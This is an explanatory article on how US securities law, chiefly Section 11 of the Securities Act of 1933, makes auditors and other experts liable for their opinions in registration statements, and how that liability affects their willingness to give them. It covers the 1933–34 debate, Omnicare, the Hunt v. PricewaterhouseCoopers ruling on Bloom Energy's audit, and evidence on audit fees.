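# Expert liability for third-party opinions and its effect on the willingness to give them

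## How US securities law makes an expert liable for an opinion

Expert liability is the legal responsibility that an outside professional takes on when a company uses the professional's opinion to sell securities. In the United States it comes mainly from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the 1929 crash. Before a company can sell shares or bonds to the public, it must file a disclosure document called a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company is the issuer of the securities, and the investment banks that sell them to investors are the underwriters. Most of a registration statement is the issuer's own account of itself, but some parts rely on outside professionals, such as the accounting firm that audited the books, an engineer who estimated the ore in a mine, or an appraiser who valued a building. If one of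 those parts is false, investors can sue the professional as well as the issuer.

Congress wanted experts to be careful, and making them liable for false opinions is a fairly good way to achieve that. But experts can usually decline to give an opinion, and a sensible professional may do so if the possible loss is large and the fee small. Investors then get no independent opinion. Accountants raised this objection within months of the Act's passage. It has since come up for credit rating agencies, investment banks, appraisers, mining engineers and the firms that verify greenhouse-gas reports, and now for independent auditors of AI developers' safety claims. The strength of the objection depends on what an expert risks by giving an opinion.

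### From the expert's desk to the registration statement

Suppose a company preparing to sell shares wants to quote an appraiser's valuation of its warehouses in its registration statement. At this point the appraiser has no liability under Section 11. Section 7 of the Act (*Information required in registration statement*) requires the issuer to file the written consent of any accountant, engineer, appraiser or other person "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him" if the registration statement names that person as having prepared or certified part of it. The same rule applies to a report that the expert wrote for use in connection with the offering. If the expert wrote the report for some other purpose, consent is still required, but the SEC may waive it where getting it would be impracticable or an undue hardship.

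SEC Rule 436, *Consents required in special cases* in the Code of Federal Regulations, specifies when an issuer must file an expert's consent. Under paragraph (a), an issuer that quotes or summarizes an expert's report or opinion "as such" must file a consent that expressly covers the quotation or summary. Paragraph (b) also requires a consent if the issuer states that an expert has "reviewed or passed upon" information and presents the information on that expert's authority. The words "as such" matter in practice because an issuer that reads the appraisal, forms its own view of what the warehouses are worth and publishes the figure as its own has not quoted the appraiser's opinion as an opinion.

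The rule has exceptions. An accountant's review of unaudited interim accounts, which is much lighter than an audit, does not count as an expert's report under Section 11, and credit ratings had a separate exemption until 2010. The class of possible experts is otherwise open-ended. In October 1933, James Landis, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (which administered the Act before the SEC existed), told an audience of accountants that he hoped, as a matter of professional pride, that the Act's phrase about professions would include lawyers. His address, *The Securities Act of 1933* (Landis, 1933), is the best statement of the case for the liability by someone who had to administer it.

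Section 11(a)(4), in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, applies to an expert only if he "has with his consent been named" as having prepared or certified part of the registration statement, or a report or valuation used in connection with it. An expert can therefore avoid Section 11 liability by refusing consent. A company going public must present audited financial statements, so it cannot make the offering if no auditor will consent, but it can often drop an appraisal if the appraiser refuses.

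### What a buyer has to prove

Suppose the appraiser consents, the registration statement takes effect, and the shares sell. A year later it emerges that two of the warehouses had structural damage and the valuation was far too high. Section 11 gives a right to sue to "any person acquiring such security" if any part of the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. Someone who bought the shares on an exchange months later, rather than from the issuer or an underwriter, can sue too, although the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that the buyer must be able to trace the shares to the registration statement in question.

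The possible defendants are everyone who signed the registration statement or is named in it as an incoming director, the issuer's directors, the experts, and the underwriters. A director or an underwriter may be liable for any false statement in the registration statement, but an expert is liable only for their own part, which for an appraiser is the valuation.

Within that narrower field the exposure is severe. Terrell, in *Section 11 in Review*, a guide from the law firm Bracewell for company directors and officers, describes the section as strict liability in effect, subject to certain defences. The buyer does not have to show that the appraiser meant to deceive anyone or that the false valuation caused the loss. Usually he does not have to have relied on the valuation, or even opened the registration statement. Only people who bought after the issuer had published an earnings statement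 covering at least twelve months from the effective date must prove reliance, and they can do so without proving that they read the registration statement. A buyer's claim fails if the appraiser can show that the buyer knew of the falsehood at the time of purchase.

A valuation is an opinion, and it can be hard to tell when an opinion amounts to an untrue statement of fact. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Omnicare* (2015). Landis accepted that most of accounting is a matter of opinion, but he had never seen anyone offer an investor a balance sheet and carefully explain which items were only opinions. He thought it fair to hold accountants to a standard of fact if they presented their results as facts.

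### The due diligence defence

An expert whose statement was false can still avoid liability by proving diligence. An appraiser, for example, must prove that, "after reasonable investigation", he had reasonable ground to believe that the valuation was true, and that he did believe it. The standard of reasonableness is the care of "a prudent man in the management of his own property."

An expert's opinion is judged as of the date the registration statement takes effect, which may be weeks after the expert signed it. Spencer Gordon, explaining the new Securities Act to accountants at their annual meeting in New Orleans in October 1933, said that only a prophet could vouch for what the facts would be twenty days later. According to his address, printed in the American Institute of Accountants' *Accountants and the Securities Act* (1933), the Federal Trade Commission let accountants certify their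 belief as of the date of the certificate, provided they told the Commission about anything they learned afterwards.

Gordon also made a point that matters to anyone deciding whether to consent, which is that the court or jury, not the profession, decides what counts as a reasonable investigation. An accountant can testify that he followed normal practice, and colleagues can agree, but their testimony is only evidence. *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (1968) supported Gordon's point. A federal court in New York found that the auditors, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., had failed to prove diligence, partly because the accountant who checked for changes since the balance-sheet date had asked management questions without verifying the answers.

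An expert can avoid liability in two other ways. He can prove that the issuer misquoted him, or he can withdraw before the effective date by ceasing to act and telling the SEC and the issuer in writing that he takes no responsibility for his part. Gordon thought that Congress had written the withdrawal provision with resigning directors in mind, but that its language was broad enough to cover accountants.

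Directors and underwriters have less to prove about the expertised portions of the registration statement, meaning the parts made on an expert's authority. They must prove that they reasonably investigated the rest of the statement, but for an expertised portion they need only prove that they did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. They don't have to investigate it, though they cannot rely on it blindly. Terrell cites the litigation over WorldCom, the telecommunications company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2002, where the court held that "red flags" about audited accounts oblige a defendant to inquire further.

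An expert's consent is valuable to underwriters and directors, apart from any comfort it gives investors. Once an appraiser has put his name to a valuation, they can largely stop worrying about it, because much of the legal risk they would otherwise have carried has moved to him. Douglas and Bates (1933) noted in *The Federal Securities Act of 1933*, published in the *Yale Law Journal*, that an issuer would be tempted to have an expert prepare every material fact in the registration statement.

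### How much the expert can owe

Section 11(e) sets the damages, starting from what the buyer paid, or the public offering price if that was lower. A buyer who still holds the security subtracts its value when the suit began. A buyer who sold before suing subtracts the sale price. A buyer who sold during the lawsuit subtracts the sale price only if that makes the damages smaller. The defendant can then reduce the total by proving that some or all of the fall had another cause, such as a general slump in the market or the loss of a big customer. In most lawsuits the plaintiff has to prove what caused the loss, but here the expert has to prove that something other than the misstatement caused it.

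Congress gave underwriters and outside directors further protection that experts lack. An underwriter cannot owe more than the total public price of the securities it underwrote, unless it received a special benefit from the issuer that the other underwriters did not share. Since 1995, outside directors have paid only in proportion to their share of the fault, unless they actually knew of the falsehood. Section 11 does not tie an expert's damages to the expert's fee or part in the offering. The only cap that helps experts is the general one in Section 11(g), which limits any recovery to the price at which the issuer offered the security to the public.

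Liability is also joint and several, so a buyer can collect the whole judgment from any one liable defendant. That defendant may then seek contribution from the others, although a defendant guilty of fraudulent misrepresentation cannot collect from one who was not. Contribution is worth a lot when the issuer and the underwriters are solvent but much less when the issuer has collapsed, which is a common reason for shares to fall.

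Contracts give the expert little protection. The Act voids any term that waives a buyer's rights under it, so an expert cannot disclaim the liability. The issuer can promise to reimburse the expert, but Terrell, writing about directors and officers, reports that the SEC considers such promises unenforceable in Section 11 cases, and that courts enforce them only in favour of someone without fault, or with less fault than the party who made the promise. The expert can in principle buy insurance. Time limits also protect the expert, since buyers must sue within one year of when they discovered the falsehood or should have discovered it, and in any case within three years of the public offering.

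### The same opinion outside a registration statement

The appraiser would have been much safer if the same bad valuation had reached investors by some other route. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities, covers almost any statement in almost any document, but the plaintiff has to prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness close to intent. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), a case that investors brought against an accounting firm, that negligence is not enough, so an honest but careless expert has little to fear from the rule. The plaintiff must also prove reliance and causation.

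The common law, which judges make case by case, holds people liable for carelessness, but courts have been reluctant to let strangers sue over a careless statement. The leading American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. An accounting firm had negligently certified the balance sheet of a company that was in fact insolvent, and a lender had relied on it. A note in the *St. Louis Law Review*, *Liability of Accountants to Third Parties for Negligence and Deceit*, recounts that a lower court had let the lender recover, relying on the earlier case *Glanzer v. Shepard*. In *Glanzer*, a bean seller had hired public weighers who certified the wrong weight, and they owed a duty to the buyer, for whose use they had made out the certificate.

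The higher court refused to extend that idea to make accountants liable to the world at large. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried about liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." After *Ultramares*, an accountant in New York was liable for negligence only to the client or someone in a similarly close relationship, but was liable for fraud to anyone it injured. Cardozo added that negligence could be gross enough to serve as evidence of fraud.

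Many states have since taken a middle position, set out in section 552 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977). A professional who carelessly supplies false information for others to use in business is liable to the people or limited group he intends to guide, or knows his client intends to guide. He is liable only if they justifiably relied on the information in the kind of transaction he had in mind. So if the appraiser knew that the valuation was going to a particular bank to support a loan, he would owe a duty of reasonable care to that bank, but not to everyone who later traded the company's shares.

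Under Section 11, experts can be liable to investors whose shares trace back to the registration statement. Douglas and Bates observed that Congress had gone at least as far as the plaintiff in *Ultramares* had asked the court to go. Cardozo had feared liability that was indeterminate in amount, time and class. The present statute limits all three, though the limits can still be very wide. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, claims expire after three years at most, and only buyers of the registered security can sue.

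### Whether the fee is worth the risk

An example shows how wide. Suppose investors buy 20 million shares at the offering price of $15, and the shares are worth $12 when they sue. Damages are $3 a share, or $60 million. Suppose also that the expert's fee exceeds the cost of the work by $600,000. If the only two outcomes are keeping the $600,000 and paying the $60 million in full, the engagement breaks even when

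probability of paying = profit on the engagement ÷ loss if liable = $600,000 ÷ $60,000,000 = 1 percent.

Above 1 percent, the expert loses money on average by consenting. An underwriter that sold a tenth of the same offering could owe at most $30 million, the total price of the two million shares it underwrote at $15 each. The expert could owe up to the full $300 million that the offering raised.

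The 1 percent break-even figure leaves out the cost of defending a lawsuit, which an expert pays even if it wins. A 5 percent chance of a suit that costs $4 million to defend has an expected cost of $200,000, which lowers the break-even chance of paying the damages to about two-thirds of a percent. Other omissions make the 1 percent figure too low. If the expert can prove that only $1 of the $3 fall came from its error, the damages are $20 million and the break-even chance is 3 percent. If solvent co-defendants pay half of the $60 million, it is 2 percent. Settlements and insurance would also change it. The numbers are invented and nobody should rely on them, but they show why giving an opinion for a modest fee can be a bad bargain even when the chance of error is small.

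A firm with only $6 million cannot lose $60 million, so its break-even chance is 10 percent, ten times that of a well-capitalized competitor. The liability therefore deters well-capitalized firms before it deters firms with little to lose, though investors would prefer the well-capitalized ones.

An expert that considers the risk of liability too high can respond in five ways. It can refuse, by turning down the work or withholding consent. It can charge more, since doubling the profit to $1.2 million doubles the break-even chance to 2 percent. It can choose safer clients, who are less likely to make a false statement or be sued. It can weaken the opinion, by narrowing what it covers or adding assumptions and qualifications, so that fewer later discoveries would prove it false. Or it can let the issuer use the work without attribution, in which case the expert gives no consent and faces no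 claim under Section 11(a)(4).

Investors should mind some of these responses much more than others. If experts charge more, investors still get an opinion. A retreat to safer clients is worse, because the issuers left without a reputable expert are the ones for which an outside opinion would have been most useful. Weakening the opinion may not protect the expert. Douglas and Bates doubted that a limited certificate would protect accountants, and pointed out that if it did, the directors and underwriters would have to investigate whatever it left out. So an expert who hedges too much can expect the underwriters to object. Staying unnamed is the hardest response to judge, because the work may be as good as ever and investors may benefit from it, but they cannot tell who did it or sue that person.

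More careful work is not among the five because Congress intended it, but it makes the evidence on fees harder to interpret. James Hall, who spoke after Gordon at the accountants' meeting, went through the balance sheet item by item and asked what an accountant would now have to do. Accountants had taken branch managers' word for the cash at distant branches. They seldom had permission to write to a client's debtors, and when they did, only 75 or 80 percent of the balances came back confirmed. They had accepted officers' certificates for the quantities of stock in the warehouse. Hall expected accountants to check far more of this, perhaps even overseeing the stocktaking themselves, and expected some clients to protest strenuously at the expense. When fees rise after an increase in liability, the rise may therefore be payment for risk, extra hours, or both.

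### The dispute of 1933 and 1934

Gordon and Hall were discussing a harsher liability than the present one. Under the original Act, a buyer who still held the security could hand it to any liable defendant and demand the purchase price back, up to the offering price, whatever had caused its value to fall. Gordon gave an example of how this could affect an accountant. A company sells $1,000,000 of stock, but the accountant has overlooked $100,000 of liabilities, so the stock is really worth about $900,000. Business then turns bad for unrelated reasons, and the stock falls to $100,000. If all the original buyers still hold their shares and tender them, the accountant pays about $1,000,000 for stock worth $100,000, losing about $900,000 because of a $100,000 mistake.

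In Chicago in December 1933, a day after the repeal of Prohibition, the prominent New York accountant George O. May argued that too drastic a securities law would put the sale of securities in the worst possible hands, as Prohibition had done with liquor. According to the press release from the American Institute of Accountants (1933), he feared that "responsible people will refuse to accept the unfair liability" and would keep refusing until Congress changed the law. He complained that the liability bore no relation to the injury the accountant had caused or to the fee he had received. May was describing the break-even problem without the numbers, and his concern about who would take over the business is the same as the concern about the firm with nothing to lose.

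Douglas and Bates expected something milder. (William O. Douglas was then a law professor at Yale, and later chaired the SEC.) They thought experts were the least vulnerable defendants, because they were liable only for their own statements and already investigated for a living. They still predicted that reputable firms would be "more chary than ever" of acting for any but the more substantial issuers, and that fees would rise measurably, at least until the courts had clarified the Act. They were gloomier about company officers and directors, thinking that the risk might well deter wealthy executives and that experienced outsiders would not join the boards of large, complicated companies if each of them had to investigate the details of the business. In their view, whether these fears were legally sound was somewhat beside the point, because businesses act on what they fear courts will do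 rather than on what courts eventually hold.

Landis thought lawyers were exaggerating the danger. In theory each defendant could owe the whole offering price, but "practically, of course, no such large liability exists." A carefully floated issue was unlikely to become worthless, not every buyer would sue, and juries would disagree with one another. A defendant who did pay could seek contribution, so one defendant would bear the whole loss only if every other liable party were insolvent. Landis acknowledged that the damages went beyond compensating buyers. They were meant to deter, because the existing law of fraud had plainly failed to. He added that legal opinion tended to follow the capital market, and that lawyers would have found the Act much less frightening if their banker clients had been eager to sell bonds.

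The remark about the market has some force, because few companies wanted to sell securities in 1933 and a shortage of offerings would have proved little about the Act. But May and his colleagues were predicting refusals, not reporting them, and Landis was also making a prediction. The argument continued into May 1934, when Landis restated his case against changing the law almost word for word in *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*.

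Congress changed it on 6 June 1934. Setting the wording that Gordon quoted beside the present text shows what moved.

| | Act of 1933 | After June 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | That of a person in a fiduciary relationship, such as a trustee | That of a prudent man managing his own property |
| Remedy for a buyer who still holds the security | Purchase price back on tender, up to the offering price | Price paid, up to the offering price, minus the value at the time of suit |
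| Losses from other causes | No deduction on tender | Deducted if the defendant proves them |
| Reliance | Never necessary | Necessary for buyers after a twelve-month earnings statement |
| Other defendants' test for expertised portions | Reasonable ground to believe them true | No reasonable ground to believe them untrue |
| Ceiling for underwriters | None of their own | Public price of the securities each underwrote |
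| Time limits | Two years from discovery, ten from the offering | One year from discovery, three from the offering |

On Landis's reading, the new wording changed little, because he had already told the accountants that the fiduciary standard required only the care a prudent man takes in his own affairs. The deduction for other causes was the more important concession, and it answered May's main complaint. But Congress kept the consent requirement, the burden of proof and joint and several liability, and it did not give experts a cap on liability like the one it gave underwriters. Gordon's accountant would now owe $100,000 instead of $900,000, if he could prove that his mistake did not cause the other $800,000 of the fall.

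## When an audit opinion counts as false: Omnicare and the Bloom Energy offering

In the dispute of 1933, accountants and officials assumed that an accountant who certified false accounts would have to prove he had been careful or pay damages. Courts have since made that less certain. An auditor gives an opinion, and if the auditor honestly held it, it may not be an untrue statement of fact, even if the accounts were badly wrong. The Supreme Court set the test in 2015, in a case about the opinion that Omnicare, a pharmacy company, gave of its own conduct. Ten years later a federal appeals court applied the test to PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the auditor of a fuel-cell maker called Bloom Energy.

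### Omnicare and the three routes to liability

Omnicare provided pharmacy services to people in nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. When it offered shares to the public, it said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws." It also warned that several states had brought enforcement actions against manufacturers over payments to pharmacies, and that the federal government had "significant concerns" about some rebates. The government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued it under Section 11. The funds disclaimed any allegation of fraud and argued mainly that Omnicare's belief had been wrong.

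In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A federal appeals court had ruled otherwise. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper one last month, her statement is false, even if she didn't know about it. If she had said "I believe" our televisions have the highest resolution, the statement would be true, because she did believe it and the words "I believe" tell the listener that she might be mistaken.

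The Court rejected Omnicare's broader argument that a sincere opinion can never mislead anyone, and left investors three ways to challenge an opinion. They are easiest to see in the central sentence of an audit report, which reads roughly: "In our opinion, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the company's financial position."

An investor can show that the speaker did not hold the belief. If the audit partner signs that sentence while thinking that the company has invented some of its sales, he has made a false statement about his own mind. (If the accounts then turn out to be right after all, he is not liable, because the Court saw little harm in a lie that happens to be true.)

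An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. Suppose the auditor writes, "In our opinion the accounts present fairly the company's position, because we confirmed every large debt with the customer who owed it." If its staff wrote to only half of those customers, the claim about confirming the debts is false, even if the auditor sincerely believes the accounts are fair.

The remaining way an opinion can create liability is by omission. Suppose the auditor signs a plain opinion and believes it, but has never checked the company's bank balances and doesn't say so. A reasonable investor expects an opinion in a registration statement to be sincere, to rest on some real inquiry, and to fit what the speaker knew. Kagan's example was a company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice.

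Liability for omissions has limits. A speaker need not disclose every fact that points the other way, and a court reads the opinion together with the hedges and disclaimers around it. A clear statement of limits can therefore protect an accountant, which Douglas and Bates had doubted. The investor also has to identify a specific material fact that the speaker left out. *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers' liability for misleading statements*, by the law firm Robbins Geller, quotes the Court's requirement that the complaint "call into question the issuer's basis for offering the opinion." The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the pension funds had done that. The funds could cite a warning from one of Omnicare's own lawyers that a particular contract carried a heightened risk under the anti-kickback laws.

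### Bloom Energy's leases

*Omnicare* concerned an issuer's opinion about itself. The leading decision on an outside expert's opinion is *Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, decided on 10 November 2025 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Judge N. Randy Smith wrote for a unanimous panel.

Bloom makes fuel-cell units that generate electricity at a customer's site. Under its "managed services agreements", Bloom sold a unit to a bank, leased it back, and then subleased it to the customer. The accounting question was whether the deal with the bank counted as a sale. If the lease from the bank was an operating lease, Bloom could record revenue when the bank bought the unit. If it was a capital lease, the bank's money was closer to a loan, and Bloom could record revenue only as the customer paid over the years.

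Under the accounting rules of the time, a lease was a capital lease if it met any one of four conditions. The one that mattered here was that the lease ran for at least 75 percent of the equipment's remaining economic life. Bloom's leases typically ran for 6 to 10 years, and it estimated that the units would last 15 to 21 years. Even a 10-year lease on a 15-year unit would cover only 67 percent of the unit's life, so Bloom treated the agreements as operating leases. But if the unit lasted only 13 years, the same lease would cover 77 percent and be a capital lease. The units were a new design, and nobody yet knew how long they would last.

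PwC audited Bloom's accounts for 2016 and 2017 and gave the usual opinion that they presented the company's financial position fairly. Bloom included that opinion in the registration statement for its July 2018 offering, in which it sold about 20.7 million shares at $15 each. Under Section 11, buyers could have recovered at most the total price of those shares, roughly $310 million.

PwC itself then found the accounting problem, which it had not spotted before, while reviewing an agreement that closed in November 2019. Bloom concluded that it should have treated such agreements as capital leases, and it announced the correction in February 2020. The share price fell 13.8 percent the next day. It fell another 14.7 percent after Bloom published the corrected figures at the end of March, according to the investors' lawyers in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Porritt, Weiss and colleagues,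 2026). The two falls came to $2.21 a share, or about $46 million if investors who could sue held all 20.7 million shares.

For 2017, the last full year before the offering, Bloom overstated its revenue by more than $10 million out of $376 million (roughly 3 percent) and understated its loss by $13.7 million out of what should have been about $276 million (roughly 5 percent). Bloom considered the errors in its 2016 and 2017 accounts immaterial and those in its 2018 and 2019 accounts material. The distinction matters because Section 11 requires a material error and only the earlier accounts were in the registration statement. The courts never decided whether Bloom was right.

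### Why the claim against PwC failed

In 2019, investors had sued Bloom, nine of its officers and directors, and ten underwriters over other matters. After the correction, they added claims about the leases and made PwC a defendant. The district court noted that the complaint hardly mentioned PwC beyond stating that it had purportedly carried out a reasonable investigation. In September 2021 the court dismissed the claims against PwC, holding that the audit report was an opinion and that the investors had alleged no facts suggesting that PwC did not believe it. The court also rejected an argument that Bloom's errors were false facts embedded in the audit opinion. It allowed the investors to amend their complaint, but they conceded that doing so would be futile. They settled with all the other defendants and appealed.

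On appeal, the investors gave up any claim that the audit opinion itself was false or misleading. Section 11(a)(4) makes an accountant liable for a statement that he "prepared or certified", and the investors argued that PwC had certified Bloom's accounts and was therefore liable for the mistakes in them.

Smith treated this as a demand for strict liability and rejected it. Accountants have a due diligence defence, so the standard for them is negligence. PwC had not prepared the accounts, and SEC rules would have disqualified it as an independent auditor if it had. PwC had certified them, but an SEC rule defines certified accounts as accounts that an independent accountant has examined and "reported upon with an opinion." The certificate was therefore an opinion, and under *Omnicare* PwC would be liable only through one of the three routes, all of which the investors had abandoned.

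The court's second reason applies much more broadly. It held that Bloom's own figures for revenue, net loss and loss per share were also opinions, at least so far as they depended on how Bloom classified the leases. That classification required an estimate of how long an untested machine would last, and the registration statement explained how Bloom had classified the agreements. On this view, a number can be an opinion if the company had to use judgment to arrive at it, even without the words "we believe."

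(In passing, Smith also described Section 11 as imposing strict liability on company directors. That is a slip. Under the statute every defendant except the issuer can escape by proving diligence, and two sentences later the judge quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that only issuers are strictly liable.)

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and on 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear it. The Court gave no explanation, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Review Ninth Circuit Decision Limiting Auditor Liability* (King & Spalding, 2026), a bulletin from one of the law firms that represented PwC. The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but does not endorse it, and the Court can still take up the question in another case.

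### Whether the opinion standard guts Section 11

Before the Supreme Court refused the investors' petition, Reed Kathrein, who also represented them, warned in *Your Rights at Risk* that the ruling could make it "nearly impossible to hold expert auditors accountable" for false accounts in a public offering. He was addressing investors and had an obvious interest in alarming them. The petition sets out the arguments behind his warning.

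One of them concerns the burden of proof. Smith wrote that to win, the investors had to establish that PwC lacked reasonable ground for its belief. But reasonable ground is part of the due diligence defence, which the defendant has to prove, as the Supreme Court held in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983). PwC also holds the evidence. Investors normally see an auditor's working papers only in discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and a case dismissed on the complaint never reaches that stage. Porritt and colleagues therefore call the court's demand "systematically unachievable."

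They are right about the burden of proof, though it may not have decided the case. If PwC's only statement was a sincere opinion, there was no false statement, so the defence, which PwC had not raised, never came into play. The real disagreement is therefore about whether a certifying accountant answers for the audit report or for the client's accounts.

The investors have a good textual argument. An auditor writes its own report, so it has "prepared" the report. If it is liable only for that report, the words "or certified" in Section 11(a)(4) are redundant. The due diligence defence would also rarely matter, since an investor who gets past *Omnicare* has generally already shown that the auditor was careless or dishonest. The best reply is the SEC's definition, which treats the certificate and the opinion as the same thing. The investors themselves cite a New York district court that found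 it hard to imagine what Congress meant by a certification if not an auditor's opinion, which helps PwC at least as much as it helps them.

The industry's case rests on the division of labour between a company and its auditor. Management runs the business and writes the accounts, whereas the auditor tests a sample of the evidence and offers reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee. So SIFMA (2024), a brief in *Hunt v. PwC* from the securities industry's trade association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that an auditor's liability should go no further than the terms of its opinion. According to the Chamber's summary, the brief also asked the court to treat certain line items in a company's accounts as opinions. The court accepted both points. Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Confirms Securities Act of 1933 Does Not Impose Strict Liability* (2025), a law firm's note on the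 decision, calls it a "clear and helpful precedent" for auditors.

Smith also made a practical argument, one George May would have recognized, that holding accountants strictly liable would make audits "prohibitively expensive" and turn the accounting world upside down. The judgment contains no evidence on what audits cost or how liability affects their price. The argument also addresses a more extreme position than the investors take in their petition, which accepts that an auditor can escape liability by proving its diligence. Auditors have worked under some version of that rule since 1933, and they still audit companies that go public.

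The holding that Bloom's own figures were opinions seems harder to defend. Almost every line in a set of accounts involves judgment, from the useful life of a machine to the share of customers who will not pay. If judgment turns a number into an opinion, the issuer can escape liability too, although Congress made issuers strictly liable. *Omnicare* depended heavily on words such as "we believe", and none appeared near Bloom's revenue figure. Landis had objected to the practice of presenting judgments as plain fact, but the Ninth Circuit has now protected a company's figures presented that way as opinions, provided that the surrounding text discloses the judgment behind them.

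It is also doubtful that Bloom's mistake was about how long its machines would last. The investors had alleged that it was, and the court considered the case on that basis. But Porritt and colleagues quote Bloom as admitting that the terms of the agreements, including the provisions on default, did not meet the requirements for recording a sale. A contract's terms are easier to check than a new machine's lifespan. Porritt and colleagues add that American accounting rules require a company to correct old accounts for errors, but not for changes in its estimates. These points make the original figures look less like a guess about the future, though not plainly factual, because applying a complicated rule to a contract still takes judgment.

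Together, the two holdings leave a gap in liability, because directors and underwriters can already rely largely on the auditor for the audited accounts. If the auditor is responsible only for giving a sincere opinion, and the company's figures also count as opinions, investors who lose money on an accounting error may have nobody to sue. Something close to this happened in the Bloom case, where the district court also dismissed the accounting claims against the other defendants. The claims that survived against them included those about construction delays and the efficiency of the machines.

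### How other courts treat audit opinions

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit mostly agree that an audit report is an opinion. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, reached that conclusion in *Querub v. Moore Stephens Hong Kong* (2016), noting that audit reports are labeled "opinions" and involve considerable subjective judgment. That ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later panels. The district court in the Bloom case still followed it, along with a similar ruling from Texas. By contrast, a federal district court in California held in 2017 that an auditor's professional view of a company's accounts was "qualitatively different" from a chief executive's boast about televisions. The Bloom court saw no meaningful distinction, because both speak from professional knowledge. *Hunt* has now settled the point for California.

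The Second Circuit has been less forgiving of auditors' statements about their own work. Audit reports normally state that the auditor followed the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of listed companies. In December 2024 the court revived a fraud claim against the accounting firm BDO, which had made this statement in its report on the insurer AmTrust. Investors alleged that BDO had not followed the standards, and the court accepted that the statement could matter to a reasonable investor. The claim came under Rule 10b-5, so the investors still had to prove scienter.

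Courts agree much less about whether a company's reported figures are facts. Porritt and colleagues list decisions from seven other circuits that treated misstated or restated figures as false statements of fact. In one of them, *Sherman v. Abengoa* (2025), the Second Circuit allowed a Section 11 claim over a method of accounting for long construction projects, which requires plenty of judgment. Porritt and colleagues also cite the Ninth Circuit's own *Worlds of Wonder* (1994), where the court called the accounting questions enormously complex and still sent the auditor to trial to prove its diligence. Smith did not discuss that part of the case. Most of the listed decisions concern what the company stated, so they conflict with the ruling on Bloom's figures but not with the ruling on audit reports. An auditor outside the western states cannot count on the part of *Hunt* that deals with the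 figures.

### The expert who is sincere but careless

Smith wrote in *Hunt* that *Omnicare* "did not insulate accountants from liability", and kept all three routes to liability open. Another passage in the judgment, read alone, would protect even a careless auditor who sincerely held the opinion. But the investors had abandoned the three routes and did not explain what more PwC should have done, so *Hunt* is a poor guide to how a court would treat an auditor whose failings a complaint described in detail.

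An auditor's liability for an honest but careless opinion depends largely on the kind of carelessness. An auditor might, for example, honestly believe accounts that overstate a company's inventory. If its staff never attended a stock count that auditing standards call for, investors have a good claim based on omission, because they were entitled to assume that the opinion rested on a proper audit. If the auditor reported that its staff had counted the goods in all twelve warehouses when they had visited only eleven, it misstated a fact and would have to prove due diligence. If the staff did all the counting but then accepted a foolish estimate of what the older goods would sell for, the auditor is probably safe in the Ninth Circuit unless it knew facts that conflicted with its opinion. Under the investors' reading of the statute, it would have to show reasonable ground for its belief, and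 it might fail.

Investors also need to describe what the auditor failed to do before they can see its papers, so they depend on a regulator's findings, a former employee or a public admission. Suppose, to use invented figures, that accounts turn out to be materially false in 4 percent of offerings, that the auditor was careless in half of those cases, and that investors can find out how in a quarter of the careless ones. On the investors' reading, the auditor would have to defend its work in 4 percent of offerings and would deserve to lose in 2 percent. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, it would face a serious claim in only 0.5 percent. An expert who breaks even at a 1 percent chance of paying would turn down the work under the investors' reading and accept it under the Ninth Circuit's.

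PwC won, but it was a party to the Bloom litigation for about six years, from 2020 until the Supreme Court's refusal in 2026. The district court had dismissed the claims against it in 2021, and no court ever examined its audit. *Hunt* binds only federal courts in the western states, and an expert has to decide whether to consent before anyone knows what will go wrong or where the investors will sue. A cautious expert would therefore still allow for having to prove its diligence.

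## Auditors of companies going public: higher fees and safer clients

In 1933 George May expected responsible accountants to refuse to work under the new Securities Act. Congress softened the Act within a year, and accountants have been consenting ever since. They have more bargaining power than most experts, because a company can't go public without an audit and has to pay what at least one auditor will accept. If liability matters to auditors, it probably affects their fees, the care they take and the clients they accept. There is more evidence about fees than about clients, because nobody publishes a list of the companies that auditors turned away.

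### The same companies under two liability rules

Every audit in a registration statement carries Section 11 liability, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, found one by looking at companies on both sides of an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. The audit report on the accounts before the IPO goes into the registration statement, and Section 11 applies. Afterwards the company files annual reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and an investor who sues the auditor over one of those usually has to prove intent or recklessness under Rule 10b-5. (The division isn't perfectly clean. If the company later sells more shares, its annual audits can go into a new registration statement, and the auditor has to consent again.)

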